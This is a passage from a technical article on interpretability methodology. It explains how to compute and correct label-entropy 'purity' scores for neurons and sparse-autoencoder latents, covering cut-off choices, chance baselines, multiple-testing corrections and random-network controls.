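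The remedy is to use several sets of labels, such as objects, colours, textures and materials, and compute a purity for each. If the top 50 photos for a latent are all blue and spread evenly over ten kinds of object, the latent has an object purity of 0 and a colour purity of 1. The images used in Network Dissection have labels of all these kinds. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos and added some attributes that could help with latents like PatchSAE's. One marks toys, drawings and other artificial versions of an object, and another marks objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture.

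Such labels take a lot of human work to produce, and each new set tried makes it more likely that a meaningless dimension will look pure by chance. It makes sense to report the purity for every set tried, including those where it is low.

### Several labels, missing labels and wrong labels

The purity formula assumes that every item has exactly one correct label. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation photos show objects from more than one class, 3.8% show no object from any class, and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, reports that roughly 40% of photos show more than one class and roughly 5% show none. The original label usually reflects the search query that retrieved the photo, and often doesn't name the most prominent object in it.

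A photo can have more than one label. If all of a dimension's top ten photos show a dog and six also show a sofa, counting every label gives 10 dog labels and 6 sofa labels, for an entropy of 0.95 bits. Giving each photo one vote, split equally among its labels, gives dogs 7 votes and sofas 3, for an entropy of 0.88 bits. Both methods make the dimension look quite mixed, although every photo contains a dog.

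The share of photos that contain the most common label is 100% here, and is worth reporting alongside the entropy. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) count by photo in this way in *SPARC*, using Open Images, where each photo has several labels. They warn that the quality and granularity of the labels limit the score. The share would also be 100% for a dimension that responds to sofas if its top photos all happened to include a dog. If the labels include boxes around objects, as the new ImageNet labels do, the analyst can crop each photo to one object and rank the crops instead, though cropping removes any background the dimension responds to.

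**Missing labels.** Suppose a top 20 contains 12 dogs, 3 cats and 5 photos without a label, and there are ten possible labels.

| Treatment of the 5 photos | Entropy (bits) | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| All are dogs (best case) | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Leave them out | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Each has a different new label (worst case) | 1.93 | 0.42 |

Leaving out the unlabelled photos gives a score close to the best case, because it assumes that the missing labels follow the same pattern as the known ones. That may be reasonable if annotators skipped photos at random, but not if they skipped the hard-to-name ones. Treating "unlabelled" as a label is risky, since a top set of 20 unrelated, unlabelled photos would then have a purity of 1. The best and worst cases take a minute to compute and show how much the missing labels matter.

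**Wrong labels.** Labeling errors can make a good dimension look worse than it is. If 6 of a dog latent's top 50 photos have wrong labels, its entropy rises from 0 to 0.53 bits when all six have the same wrong label, and to 0.84 bits when each has a different one. Average error rates are a poor guide to any one latent, because some classes are much harder to label than others. Volkov and colleagues corrected one photo from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", two snakes that look nearly identical to non-experts, after tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Estimates of the overall error rate have also risen since Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller put it at 6% or more in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

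Top sets are small enough to relabel by hand. Annotators should not know which dimension a photo came from, and should see other photos mixed in, or they may label what they expect to find. A multimodal language model can help check their labels. In a case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators looked again at difficult photos where GPT-4o's answers had differed from theirs, and about half the time they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

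## Choosing the cut-offs and reading the curve

The shape of a purity curve depends on both the dimension and the rule for setting the cut-offs. The same dimension can have a flat curve under one rule and a steep curve under another.

### Five kinds of cut-off

The table gives the number of photos that each rule keeps for two hypothetical dimensions, both scored on the same 10,000 photos. The first is a sparse latent that is active on 60 photos, with activations spread evenly between 0 and 10. The second is dense, with a different value for every photo, and its values follow a bell curve centred on zero.

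| Cut-off | Sparse latent | Dense dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 photos | 200, of which 140 are zeros | 200 |
| Top 1% | 100, of which 40 are zeros | 100 |
| At least half the maximum | about 30 | about 270 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | about 55 | about 230 |
| Every non-zero value | 60 | 10,000 |

A fixed count gives every dimension a top set of the same size. That makes scores easier to compare, because small sets look purer than large ones by chance alone. A percentile also gives every dimension the same size of set, but that size grows with the dataset and can exceed the number of photos in a class. For example, the top 0.5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos is 250 photos. Each class has only 50, so with class names as labels the majority share cannot exceed 20%.

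A cut-off set at a fraction of the maximum activation adjusts to each neuron's range of values. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) compares several cut-offs, counting an image as activating a neuron if its value is above zero, at least 50% of the neuron's maximum or at least 80%. The number of items kept depends on how quickly the activations fall off. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that latents that respond to a single token drop to about 0.3 of their maximum by the tenth-ranked token, while polysemantic latents are still at about 0.65. A cut-off at half the maximum would therefore keep fewer than ten tokens for a typical single-token latent and more than ten for a typical polysemantic one. This difference in the number of tokens would by itself widen the measured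 gap in purity.

This rule can also fail because of one extreme value. If a single photo gave the sparse latent an activation of 100, the cut-off would be 50, and the top set would contain only that photo, giving a purity of 1. *TopK Language Models* reduces this risk by using 70% of the 99.9th percentile instead of half the maximum. With 10,000 photos, about ten would have to be extreme before that cut-off moved much.

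Cut-offs set in standard deviations suit dense dimensions with a bell-shaped distribution, where a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean always keeps about 2.3% of the items. On sparse latents, the same cut-off can keep all the active items or none. If a latent is 1 on a fraction p of the items and 0 on the rest, its active items lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. For a latent active on 1% of items this is about 10, so any ordinary cut-off keeps all the active items. For a latent active on 30% it is only about 1.5, so a cut-off of two standard deviations keeps nothing.

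Keeping every non-zero activation includes everything a sparse latent responds to, but the top sets can differ greatly in size. Jacquier and colleagues compute majority share this way on ImageNet's validation photos. Their SAEs have 8,192 latents, a fixed number of which are active on each photo. The average latent is active on about 195 photos when that number is 32, and on about 781 when it is 128. Since each class has 50 photos, a latent that fires at the average rate can have a majority share of at most 0.26 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The averages they report for SAEs trained on a supervised image classifier are 0.244 and 0.065. Latents that fire rarely can exceed these limits, so an average can too, but much of the drop probably comes from larger sets rather than less coherent latents. Weighting by activation raises the 0.065 to 0.224, so the strongest activations are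 far more concentrated in one class than the weak ones.

### Flat curves and falling curves

The film and music recommenders that Arviv and colleagues studied provide some real curves, though these show the share of matching items, not entropy. One recommender uses matrix factorisation (MF), and the other uses neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which replaces the dot product with a small neural network. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of matching items among those ranked 21st to 50th.

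| Latent | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Ranks 21–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy films (MF) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Country music (MF) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Country music (NCF) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Horror films (NCF) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The comedy latent has the flat, high curve that a dimension for one concept should have, but it would have the same curve if it responded only to romantic comedies. The sweep may also stop too early, since fifty films can be a small part of a common genre and the curve might fall at larger cut-offs.

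The NCF country latent falls from 1.00 for its top 10 artists to 0.75 for the top 20 and 0.40 for the top 50. These figures understate the drop because each larger set includes the smaller ones. Only 5 of the 30 artists ranked 21st to 50th match the label. Arviv and colleagues list country among the music concepts with "near-perfect alignment", which is true of the top 10 but not of the top 50.

Researchers usually take a falling curve to mean that a dimension has a clear peak and a mixed remainder, but the curve can also fall because the dataset has run out of matching items. If the catalogue had only 20 country artists, even a perfect latent would score 0.40 at 50. A shortage cannot fully explain the fall here, because the MF latent found 28 country artists in the same music dataset. A perfect latent would therefore score at least 0.56 at 50, and all of its top 20 would be country artists,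 rather than 15.

Missing labels are harder to rule out. Arviv and colleagues often blame them for such declines, along with noisy labels and ambiguous genres. There is also a selection effect. GPT-4.5 named each latent after seeing its top items, so the name is likely to fit those items best.

Falling curves are common elsewhere. The average majority share that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report for CLIP's image features drops from 0.80 in the top 10 to 0.53 over all samples. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for describing neurons automatically, found that its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% contained different concepts only slightly related to the description. The fit declined less for colours than for more complex concepts. This was partly expected, because the dataset had few images of each complex concept, so running out of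 items is a more plausible explanation there than for the country latent.

### What the lower activations contain

A fall in purity would matter less if most of a neuron's effect on the network came from its highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a score for its top ten images would miss its response to the animals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) similarly reports that masking lower ranges of activation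 changed a network's predictions about as much as masking the highest range.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges to find out what neurons respond to at all levels of activation. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched the active parts of the images. They then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% fired for unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. One neuron's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had estimated 31%.

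La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. The rise from 31% to 85% could also occur because five ranges give five chances to find something unrelated. If each range had a 31% chance, independently of the others, 84% of neurons would fail at least once. The ranges of one neuron are surely not independent, but the rise does not prove that the lower activations are more mixed than the top ones.

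The lowest activations often carry little information. In 93% of the neurons, the lowest range matched only a default label such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. Other neurons became more general at lower activations without becoming mixed. One responded to streets throughout its range, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. With narrow labels, the purity curve of a neuron like this would fall even though the neuron's meaning hardly changes.

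*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures how often a neuron is active on images that do not show the concept it is labelled with, using cut-offs at 0, 20, 40 and 60% of the neuron's maximum activation. At the 0% cut-off, a neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip that divides the two sides of a road) was active on 96% of images that showed one, but also on 85% of images that did not. The second figure fell to 58%, 20% and 3% at the higher cut-offs.

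These percentages are shares of the non-matching images, but the paper treats them as shares of the top set. It reports that 12.4% of images without a buffet activate the "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum, and infers that at most about 12.4% of the neuron's detections are wrong. If one image in 100 showed a buffet, the neuron would fire on about 12 of the other 99, and at least 92% of its detections would be wrong. A neuron can therefore fire on a small share of non-matching images and still have a very impure top set.

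### Low curves and rising curves

A curve that is low throughout suggests that the dimension doesn't represent a single concept. It could also mean that the labels don't suit the concept, as when the concept is "dog" and ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, or that the analyst is looking at the wrong end of the dimension.

Checking only the highest values of a feature can miss a category concentrated at its lowest values. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orus, 2025) gives an example from small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In one layer, two smaller arrays replace the usual matrix of weights, and the link between them carries 32 internal features. For one feature, the most common digit made up only 36% of the 100 images with the highest values, but the 100 images with the lowest values all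 showed the digit 0.

Curves that rise as the cut-off loosens are less common, and many are probably noise. The horror latent's score rises from 0.90 to 0.96, but only because one of its top ten films lacks the label. A single film changes the score by 0.10 in the top ten and by 0.02 in the top 50.

A rise can also mean that the concept lies below the top of the range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) argues that each concept tends to occupy its own band of a neuron's activations. In one neuron of the language model Llama, news stories near the middle of the science and technology band were about topics such as microprocessors, while stories at its upper edge mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi. A neuron like this could look purer in a larger top set than in a small one. The examples are suggestive at best, since they include only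 three stories for each part of the band.

An intervention provides better evidence. Haider and colleagues set neurons to zero only when their activation fell within a band of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean for a chosen concept. In GPT-2, an older language model, this lowered accuracy on the chosen news topic by 85 percentage points, compared with 87 when the neurons were silenced completely. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 6 points instead of 16. In Llama the bands were much less selective, and accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points, compared with 66 under complete silencing. If two concepts have the same spread, bands this wide overlap unless their means are at least five standard deviations apart.

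### A sweep that reverses the conclusion

Hamreras and colleagues also show how much a conclusion can depend on the cut-off. For each of their 32 features, they calculated the average activation for each digit and expressed it as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of the ten averages. They counted a feature as firing for a digit if this number exceeded a threshold in either direction. They varied the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 and averaged the results over five training runs.

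At a threshold of 1.0, 98.75% of the active features fired for more than one digit. At 1.5, about half fired for only one digit, and at 2.0 all of them did. A researcher who had tried only one threshold could therefore have called nearly all the features polysemantic (at 1.0) or all of them monosemantic (at 2.0).

However, the result at 2.0 is almost inevitable. The squares of ten standardised values add up to 10. If two digits were both above 2, their squares would come to more than 8. The other eight values would have to add up to less than −4, because all ten sum to zero, and their squares would then add more than 2, taking the total past 10. A feature can therefore fire for two digits at this threshold only if one is far above the mean and the other far below it. The result at 0.5, the loose end of the range, is hardly more informative. The average feature fired for 6.5 digits there,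 and ten random values from a bell curve would give about 6.2.

Many features also dropped out as the threshold rose. At 2.0, only 8 to 17 of the 32 fired for any digit, depending on the training run, so the perfect score applies to at most about half of the features. A control network with ordinary layers produced nearly the same curve, and Hamreras and colleagues accept that the pattern is not specific to their architecture.

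### Fixing the cut-offs in advance

An analyst who chose the cut-off after seeing the scores could have supported either conclusion about those digit features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows one way to prevent this. It counts a feature of a language model as semantic if the feature passes three tests, one of which uses entropy. It sets each test's cut-off at the median in a single calibration layer and applies the cut-offs unchanged to every other layer. The main patterns across layers remained when the paper made all three tests looser or stricter together, from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

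A reasonable default for a purity curve is a list of counts that grow by roughly equal ratios, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, written down before anyone computes a score. On a sparse latent, the sweep should end at the last non-zero item.

Another cut-off worth adding is the number of items in the dataset that have the label. If 1,000 photos show dogs, the natural cut-off for testing a dog dimension is 1,000. A low score there cannot be due to a shortage of dogs, and the share of dogs in the top set equals recall. The rule for choosing the label must also be fixed in advance, for example as the most common label in the top 10.

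A paper can publish the whole curve for each of a few dozen dimensions. If there are thousands, the smallest top set, the set matched to the label's size and the largest set are probably enough to show each curve's shape. Each point should come with the number of items in the set and their lowest activation. An average over many dimensions should also come with the number of dimensions still active at each cut-off, since average purity can rise simply because mixed dimensions have dropped out.

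Adding separate bands, such as ranks 1–10, 11–30 and 31–100, exposes changes that nested sets smooth over, like the country latent's fall to 17%. Looking at some of the items also helps. Jacquier and colleagues show ten images each from the top, middle and bottom of a latent's active range. In their examples, the images for an ordinary SAE's latents become less coherent away from the top, while penalising weak activations during training keeps the main concept recognisable down to the bottom ten.

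## Correcting for chance, sample size and label frequency

A dimension that ranks items at random still has a purity above zero, and its purity curve usually falls as the cut-off loosens. A raw score therefore means little unless the analyst knows what a random ranking would score with the same number of items and the same labels.

### The small-sample floor

Twenty items can carry at most 20 different labels, so their entropy cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Purity divides by the logarithm of the whole label set, which is 9.97 bits for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even if all 20 images come from different classes, the purity is

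1 − log₂ 20 / log₂ 1000 = 0.57.

| Top set | Lowest possible purity | Average for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.08 |

The last column is calculated for classes of equal size. A meaningless dimension starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.08, so a reader could easily mistake it for one with a clear peak and a mixed remainder.

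With ten labels, the problem is small once 50 items are counted. In the earlier example of 10,000 animal photos, a random top ten has an average purity of 0.23, a random top 50 has 0.04 and a random top 200 has 0.01. The score of 0.78 for 40 dogs and 10 cats is also based on 50 items, so it hardly needs correcting.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) includes an extreme case of having too few samples per region. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each, and the paper estimates how much information an input's region provides about its label. In a digit classifier with 25 neurons per layer, 10,000 test images fell into about 9,540 regions. Nearly every image was alone in its region, and a region with one image has zero label entropy regardless of what the network has learned. The paper treats the estimate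 as uninformative in such cases.

The simplest correction is to divide the entropy by log min(n, K) instead of log K, where n is the number of items in the top set. Twenty images from 20 different classes then have a purity of 0. This works well when n is much smaller than K, but not when the two are similar. With ten labels, ten random photos still have a purity of 0.23, because they almost never include exactly one of each label.

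### The Miller–Madow correction

Another remedy is to correct the entropy, treating the top set as a sample from all the items that would rank as high in a much larger dataset. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the entropy of a sample is, on average, lower than the true entropy. The function −p log p curves downwards, so when a label's share varies from sample to sample around its true share, the function's average is lower than its value at the true share. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) attributes most of this bias to rare labels that never appear in the sample.

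The Miller–Madow correction adds an estimate of the missing entropy:

H_corrected = H + (S − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

where S is the number of labels that the larger population contains. If S is unknown, analysts commonly use the number of labels in the sample, and *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes both versions.

The correction works well on a random top 50 with ten labels. It adds 0.13 bits to the average entropy of 3.19, which gives the true value of 3.32. It fails on 20 images, each from a different one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With only the 20 observed labels counted, it adds 0.69 bits and reaches 5.01, about half of the true 9.97. With all 1,000 labels counted, it adds 36 bits, as it would even for a perfectly pure top 20. The resulting entropy is four times the possible maximum, and the purity is −3.05.

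The version that uses observed labels adds at most 0.72 bits, because S cannot exceed n. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses only five sampled answers at a time, so its largest possible correction is 0.4 nats, or 0.58 bits. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) proves that uncorrected entropy is reliable only when n is much larger than S, and the Miller–Madow correction does not remove that requirement. The correction is best used only on top sets in which most labels appear several times.

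### Shuffling the labels

A permutation null avoids the need for a formula. The analyst shuffles the labels among all the items, leaves the ranking alone and recomputes the purity at every cut-off. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the average at each cut-off is the chance level P₀, and the corrected purity is

(P − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

The corrected purity is 0 at the chance level and 1 when all the images share a label. If a dimension's top 20 images include five from each of four ImageNet classes, their entropy is 2 bits and their purity is 0.80. Shuffled labels give a purity of about 0.57, so the corrected purity is about 0.54. The formula simplifies to 1 − H/H₀, where H₀ is the average entropy after shuffling. Here H₀ is 4.30 bits, very close to log₂ 20, so dividing H by log₂ min(n, K) instead gives almost the same answer.

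If each cut-off is a fixed number of items, the null distribution depends only on that number and the label frequencies, so the same shuffles can be used for every dimension. Activation-weighted scores need separate shuffles for each dimension. A few very large activations reduce the effective number of items, which raises the purity expected by chance.

The shuffles also give a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses

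p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

A small p-value does not mean that a dimension is pure. If a dimension's top 20 images come from 17 classes, three of which appear twice, the corrected purity is just 0.07, yet only about one shuffle in 1,000 gives a value that high. Related items can also produce misleadingly small p-values. Twenty frames from one video of a dog are more like one observation than 20, but shuffling frame by frame treats them as independent. Shuffling the labels of whole videos avoids this.

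### When some labels are much more common

Purity does not correct for how common each label is in the dataset. With the earlier labels "dog" (10% of the photos) and "other" (90%), even a large random top set scores 0.53 (first row below).

| Top set | Purity | Divergence from base rates (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% dogs, 90% other | 0.53 | 0 |
| All other | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Half dogs, half other | 0.00 | 0.74 |
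| 90% dogs, 10% other | 0.53 | 2.54 |
| All dogs | 1.00 | 3.32 |

The permutation null corrects the first row, but it gives the half-and-half set a purity of −1.13, although dogs are five times as common there as in the dataset. The set with no dogs still gets a perfect score, even though more than a third of random sets of ten would also contain no dogs.

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the top set from the base rates:

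D = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is label k's share of the top set and qₖ its share of the dataset. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match, and rises as the top set departs from the dataset. If all K labels are equally common, D is the purity multiplied by log₂ K, so the divergence extends purity to unequal base rates. It has the same small-sample problem. Twenty images from 20 of 1,000 equally common classes have a divergence of 5.64 bits, so it needs a permutation null too.

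Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes the comparison one label at a time, using log₂(pₖ / qₖ). In the original ten-label example, dogs make up 30% of the top 1,000 and 10% of the dataset, so their PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The KL divergence is the average PMI of the labels, weighted by their shares of the top set. PMI strongly favours rare labels. If a label covers 0.01% of the dataset, a single item with that label in the top ten gives the label a PMI of nearly 10 bits.

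In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) inserted an SAE with 8,192 latents into film recommenders and used viewers' tags as labels. For each tag, they calculated how its activation was distributed over the latents, then computed the entropy of that distribution and its KL divergence from the average over all tags. Purity is calculated in the opposite direction, from a latent to its labels. They also ran the calculation this way and found many latents that responded mainly to a few tags.

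In three versions of the system, 88%, 59% and 88% of the tags had a divergence above 10. "Quentin Tarantino" scored above 14 in all three, while "boring" had the lowest score in two of them, at 5.76 and 3.15. This fits the idea that vague tags have no latent of their own, but the number of films per tag may explain part of the gap. Each film activates at most 16 of the 8,192 latents, so a tag on ten films could involve at most 160, whatever those latents mean. Shuffling the tags among the films would show how much the number of films matters. The direction of the divergence also affects the scores. Spišák and colleagues put the average distribution first in the formula, so a tag's high score comes largely from the latents it does not use.

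Meehan and Pauwels (2026), in *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, applied pointwise mutual information (PMI) to the latent dimensions of a music recommender. They kept the eight strongest dimensions for each track and computed the PMI between each dimension being active and each of 100 genres. Each dimension's highest PMI was 3.81 on average, so a typical dimension's best-matching genre was about 14 times as common among the tracks that activated it as chance would predict. Every genre was the best match for at least one dimension.

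A 14-fold increase can still leave a dimension very mixed. A genre that covers 1% of all tracks would cover only 14% of the tracks that activate the dimension. The comparison with chance is also too favorable, because it applies to a genre chosen in advance, not to the best of 100 genres.

### The Polysemanticity Index

A low corrected purity does not show whether the top items fall into a few clear groups or into none. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, designed their index to find neurons with clear groups. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, convert them to vectors with CLIP and sort them into two to five clusters. The index combines three scores:

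- S, the silhouette coefficient, measures how much closer patches are to their own cluster than to the next one.
- Q, normalised mutual information, measures how well the clusters match the images' class labels.
- D measures how clearly one text description fits each cluster, as the gap between its best and second-best matches among 1,602 prompts.

The method calibrates each score against its own set of 20 generated null values. It expresses the score as a number of standard deviations above their mean, then converts this to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance. The index is the product of the three calibrated values, so a neuron at chance on all of them has an index of 0.125.

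The calibration of Q shows why a null is necessary. If 50 patches come from 50 different classes and form two equal clusters, Q is 0.30, even though the clusters are unrelated to the classes. Shuffling the cluster assignments also gives 0.30, so the calibrated value is 0.5, which correctly indicates no relationship.

As described, the calibration of S is flawed. Its null randomly rotates the CLIP vectors, but rotation preserves every distance and therefore the silhouette of any given clustering. The null values should therefore be almost the same as the real ones. Yet S separated real neurons from the null perfectly in the last block of ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null one.) Either the code differs from the description or the result is an artefact.

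The whole index had an AUROC of 0.987 in the last block and 0.940 in the block before it. One sentence in the paper gives 0.599 for the last block, apparently a misprint. The figures for Q alone, 0.934 and 0.890, are more trustworthy because Q's null does remove the relationship between clusters and classes.

The last block also had higher scores, with a median above the 75th percentile of the previous block. Gupta and Kumar conclude that neurons become more polysemantic with depth. The higher scores may instead mean that groups in later layers are easier to name. High-scoring neurons in the earlier block responded to textures such as fur and stripes, which many classes share, and Q gives little weight to groups that cut across classes.

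To test whether the clusters affect the neurons, they took ten high-scoring neurons and replaced the most activating patch in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. A matching patch placed elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. The drop for the other cluster is puzzling, because a neuron that responds to two concepts should respond to patches of either.

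The rankings were also sensitive to the number of patches. The ranking from 40 patches had a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and the ranking from 10 had one of about 0.21.

### Choosing the purest of thousands

Papers often score thousands of dimensions and display the purest. With that many, some meaningless dimensions will look pure by chance. PatchSAE, for example, has 49,152 latents. If all of them ranked images at random and there were ten equally common labels, about 70 would have a top ten in which at least six images shared a label. If one label covered half the dataset, about 48 would have a top ten made up entirely of images with that label.

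*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reproduces the error with BERT, a language model, after randomizing its weights. Several components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these correlations.

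One such correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the dimensions selected. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most q × i/m, and keeps the first i dimensions. With q = 0.1, at most 10% of the selected dimensions should be false positives on average, provided the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

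The number of shuffles limits which dimensions this procedure can detect. If only one of 10,000 dimensions is real, detecting it requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less, which takes about 100,000 shuffles. If 1,000 are real and easy to detect, 99 shuffles can be enough.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the same rate with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents. The copies imitate the correlations among the latents but are built without the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from the latents and copies together. An irrelevant latent is as likely to contribute less to the prediction than its copy as it is to contribute more, so the number of latents that contribute much less than their copies estimates how many contribute much more by chance.

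The experiment used 512 of the most active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the sentiment of 4,096 film reviews. At q = 0.1 it selected 129 latents. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but failing to select a latent does not prove it is irrelevant. The guarantee is only approximate here because the method draws the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE latents are mostly zero.

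Knockoffs don't measure purity either. The highest-ranked latent was active on 74% of the reviews, so it could help predict sentiment without standing for any one concept. A simpler way to screen for purity is to use p-values from shuffled labels with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst can also select the purest dimensions on half of the items and report their purity on the other half. Including a few randomly chosen dimensions shows readers roughly what the rest look like.

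### Random directions and untrained networks

Even a dimension that easily beats shuffled labels may owe little of its purity to its particular direction or to training. If a representation places dogs in one region and cats in another, many arbitrary directions will rank one group above the other. A suitable baseline ranks the items along random directions and computes the same purity curves. Olson and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with random vectors, and their SAE latents did far better. Items rarely score exactly zero on a random direction, so comparisons with sparse latents should use the same number of top-ranked items for both.

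Training may add less to an SAE's interpretability than it appears to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues test this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by training SAEs on language models while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A language model given written descriptions of these latents predicted when they would fire, and its accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

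That constraint still leaves room for learning. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction at the limit of the constraint can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature that was unrelated to its starting point. Freezing the encoder completely is a stricter test, because the encoder determines what activates each latent. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an accuracy above 0.7. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues picked the best single latent for each concept, the frozen encoder scored 0.65 and the ordinary SAE 0.70. They attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

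Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps separate what the network learned from what was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained classifiers to predict sentiment from each layer of BERT and from 100 copies with random weights. Classifiers trained on BERT's layers all did better than chance, but none did significantly better than those trained on the random copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only the classifiers trained on BERT's middle layers significantly beat the random copies. The input words carry much of the information needed for these tasks, and random layers preserve enough of it for a classifier to use.

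Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about entropy in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Scores for how accurately written descriptions predicted the latents' activations were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance.

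Heap and colleagues also computed an activation-weighted entropy over each latent's top examples, with token identities as the labels. It tended to be lower for the random models than for the trained ones, so the random models' latents were purer by this measure. In the trained models the entropy rose with depth, which they expected because later layers should represent more abstract features that don't depend on a single token. When tokens are the labels, a fall in purity from layer to layer can therefore be a sign of learning.

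## Comparing whole representations

Purity describes a single dimension, but researchers usually want to know whether one model or SAE is more interpretable than another. To turn thousands of scores into one claim, they have to decide which dimensions to include, how to weight them and which summary to report. Any of these decisions can change which model or SAE ranks higher.

### Dead latents

A dead latent never fires on the test items, so it has no top set and its purity is undefined. Leaving dead latents out of the average can overstate the quality of an SAE that has many of them. Suppose one SAE has 1,000 latents, of which 400 are dead and the rest have a purity of 0.9, and another has 1,000 active latents with a purity of 0.6. The first SAE has the higher average if only active latents count (0.9 versus 0.6), but the lower average if dead latents count as zero (0.54 versus 0.6).

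Counting dead latents as having zero purity is harsh, since a dead latent doesn't mislead anybody. It makes more sense when the goal is to measure how useful a dictionary of a given size is as a whole. Reporting the number of dead latents next to the average lets readers calculate the average with or without them.

### The mean and the full distribution

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports the best, mean and worst scores for SAEs of different widths. The score measures the similarity of images and doesn't use labels, but summarising it poses the same problem as summarising label entropy. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of CLIP.

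| Latents | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

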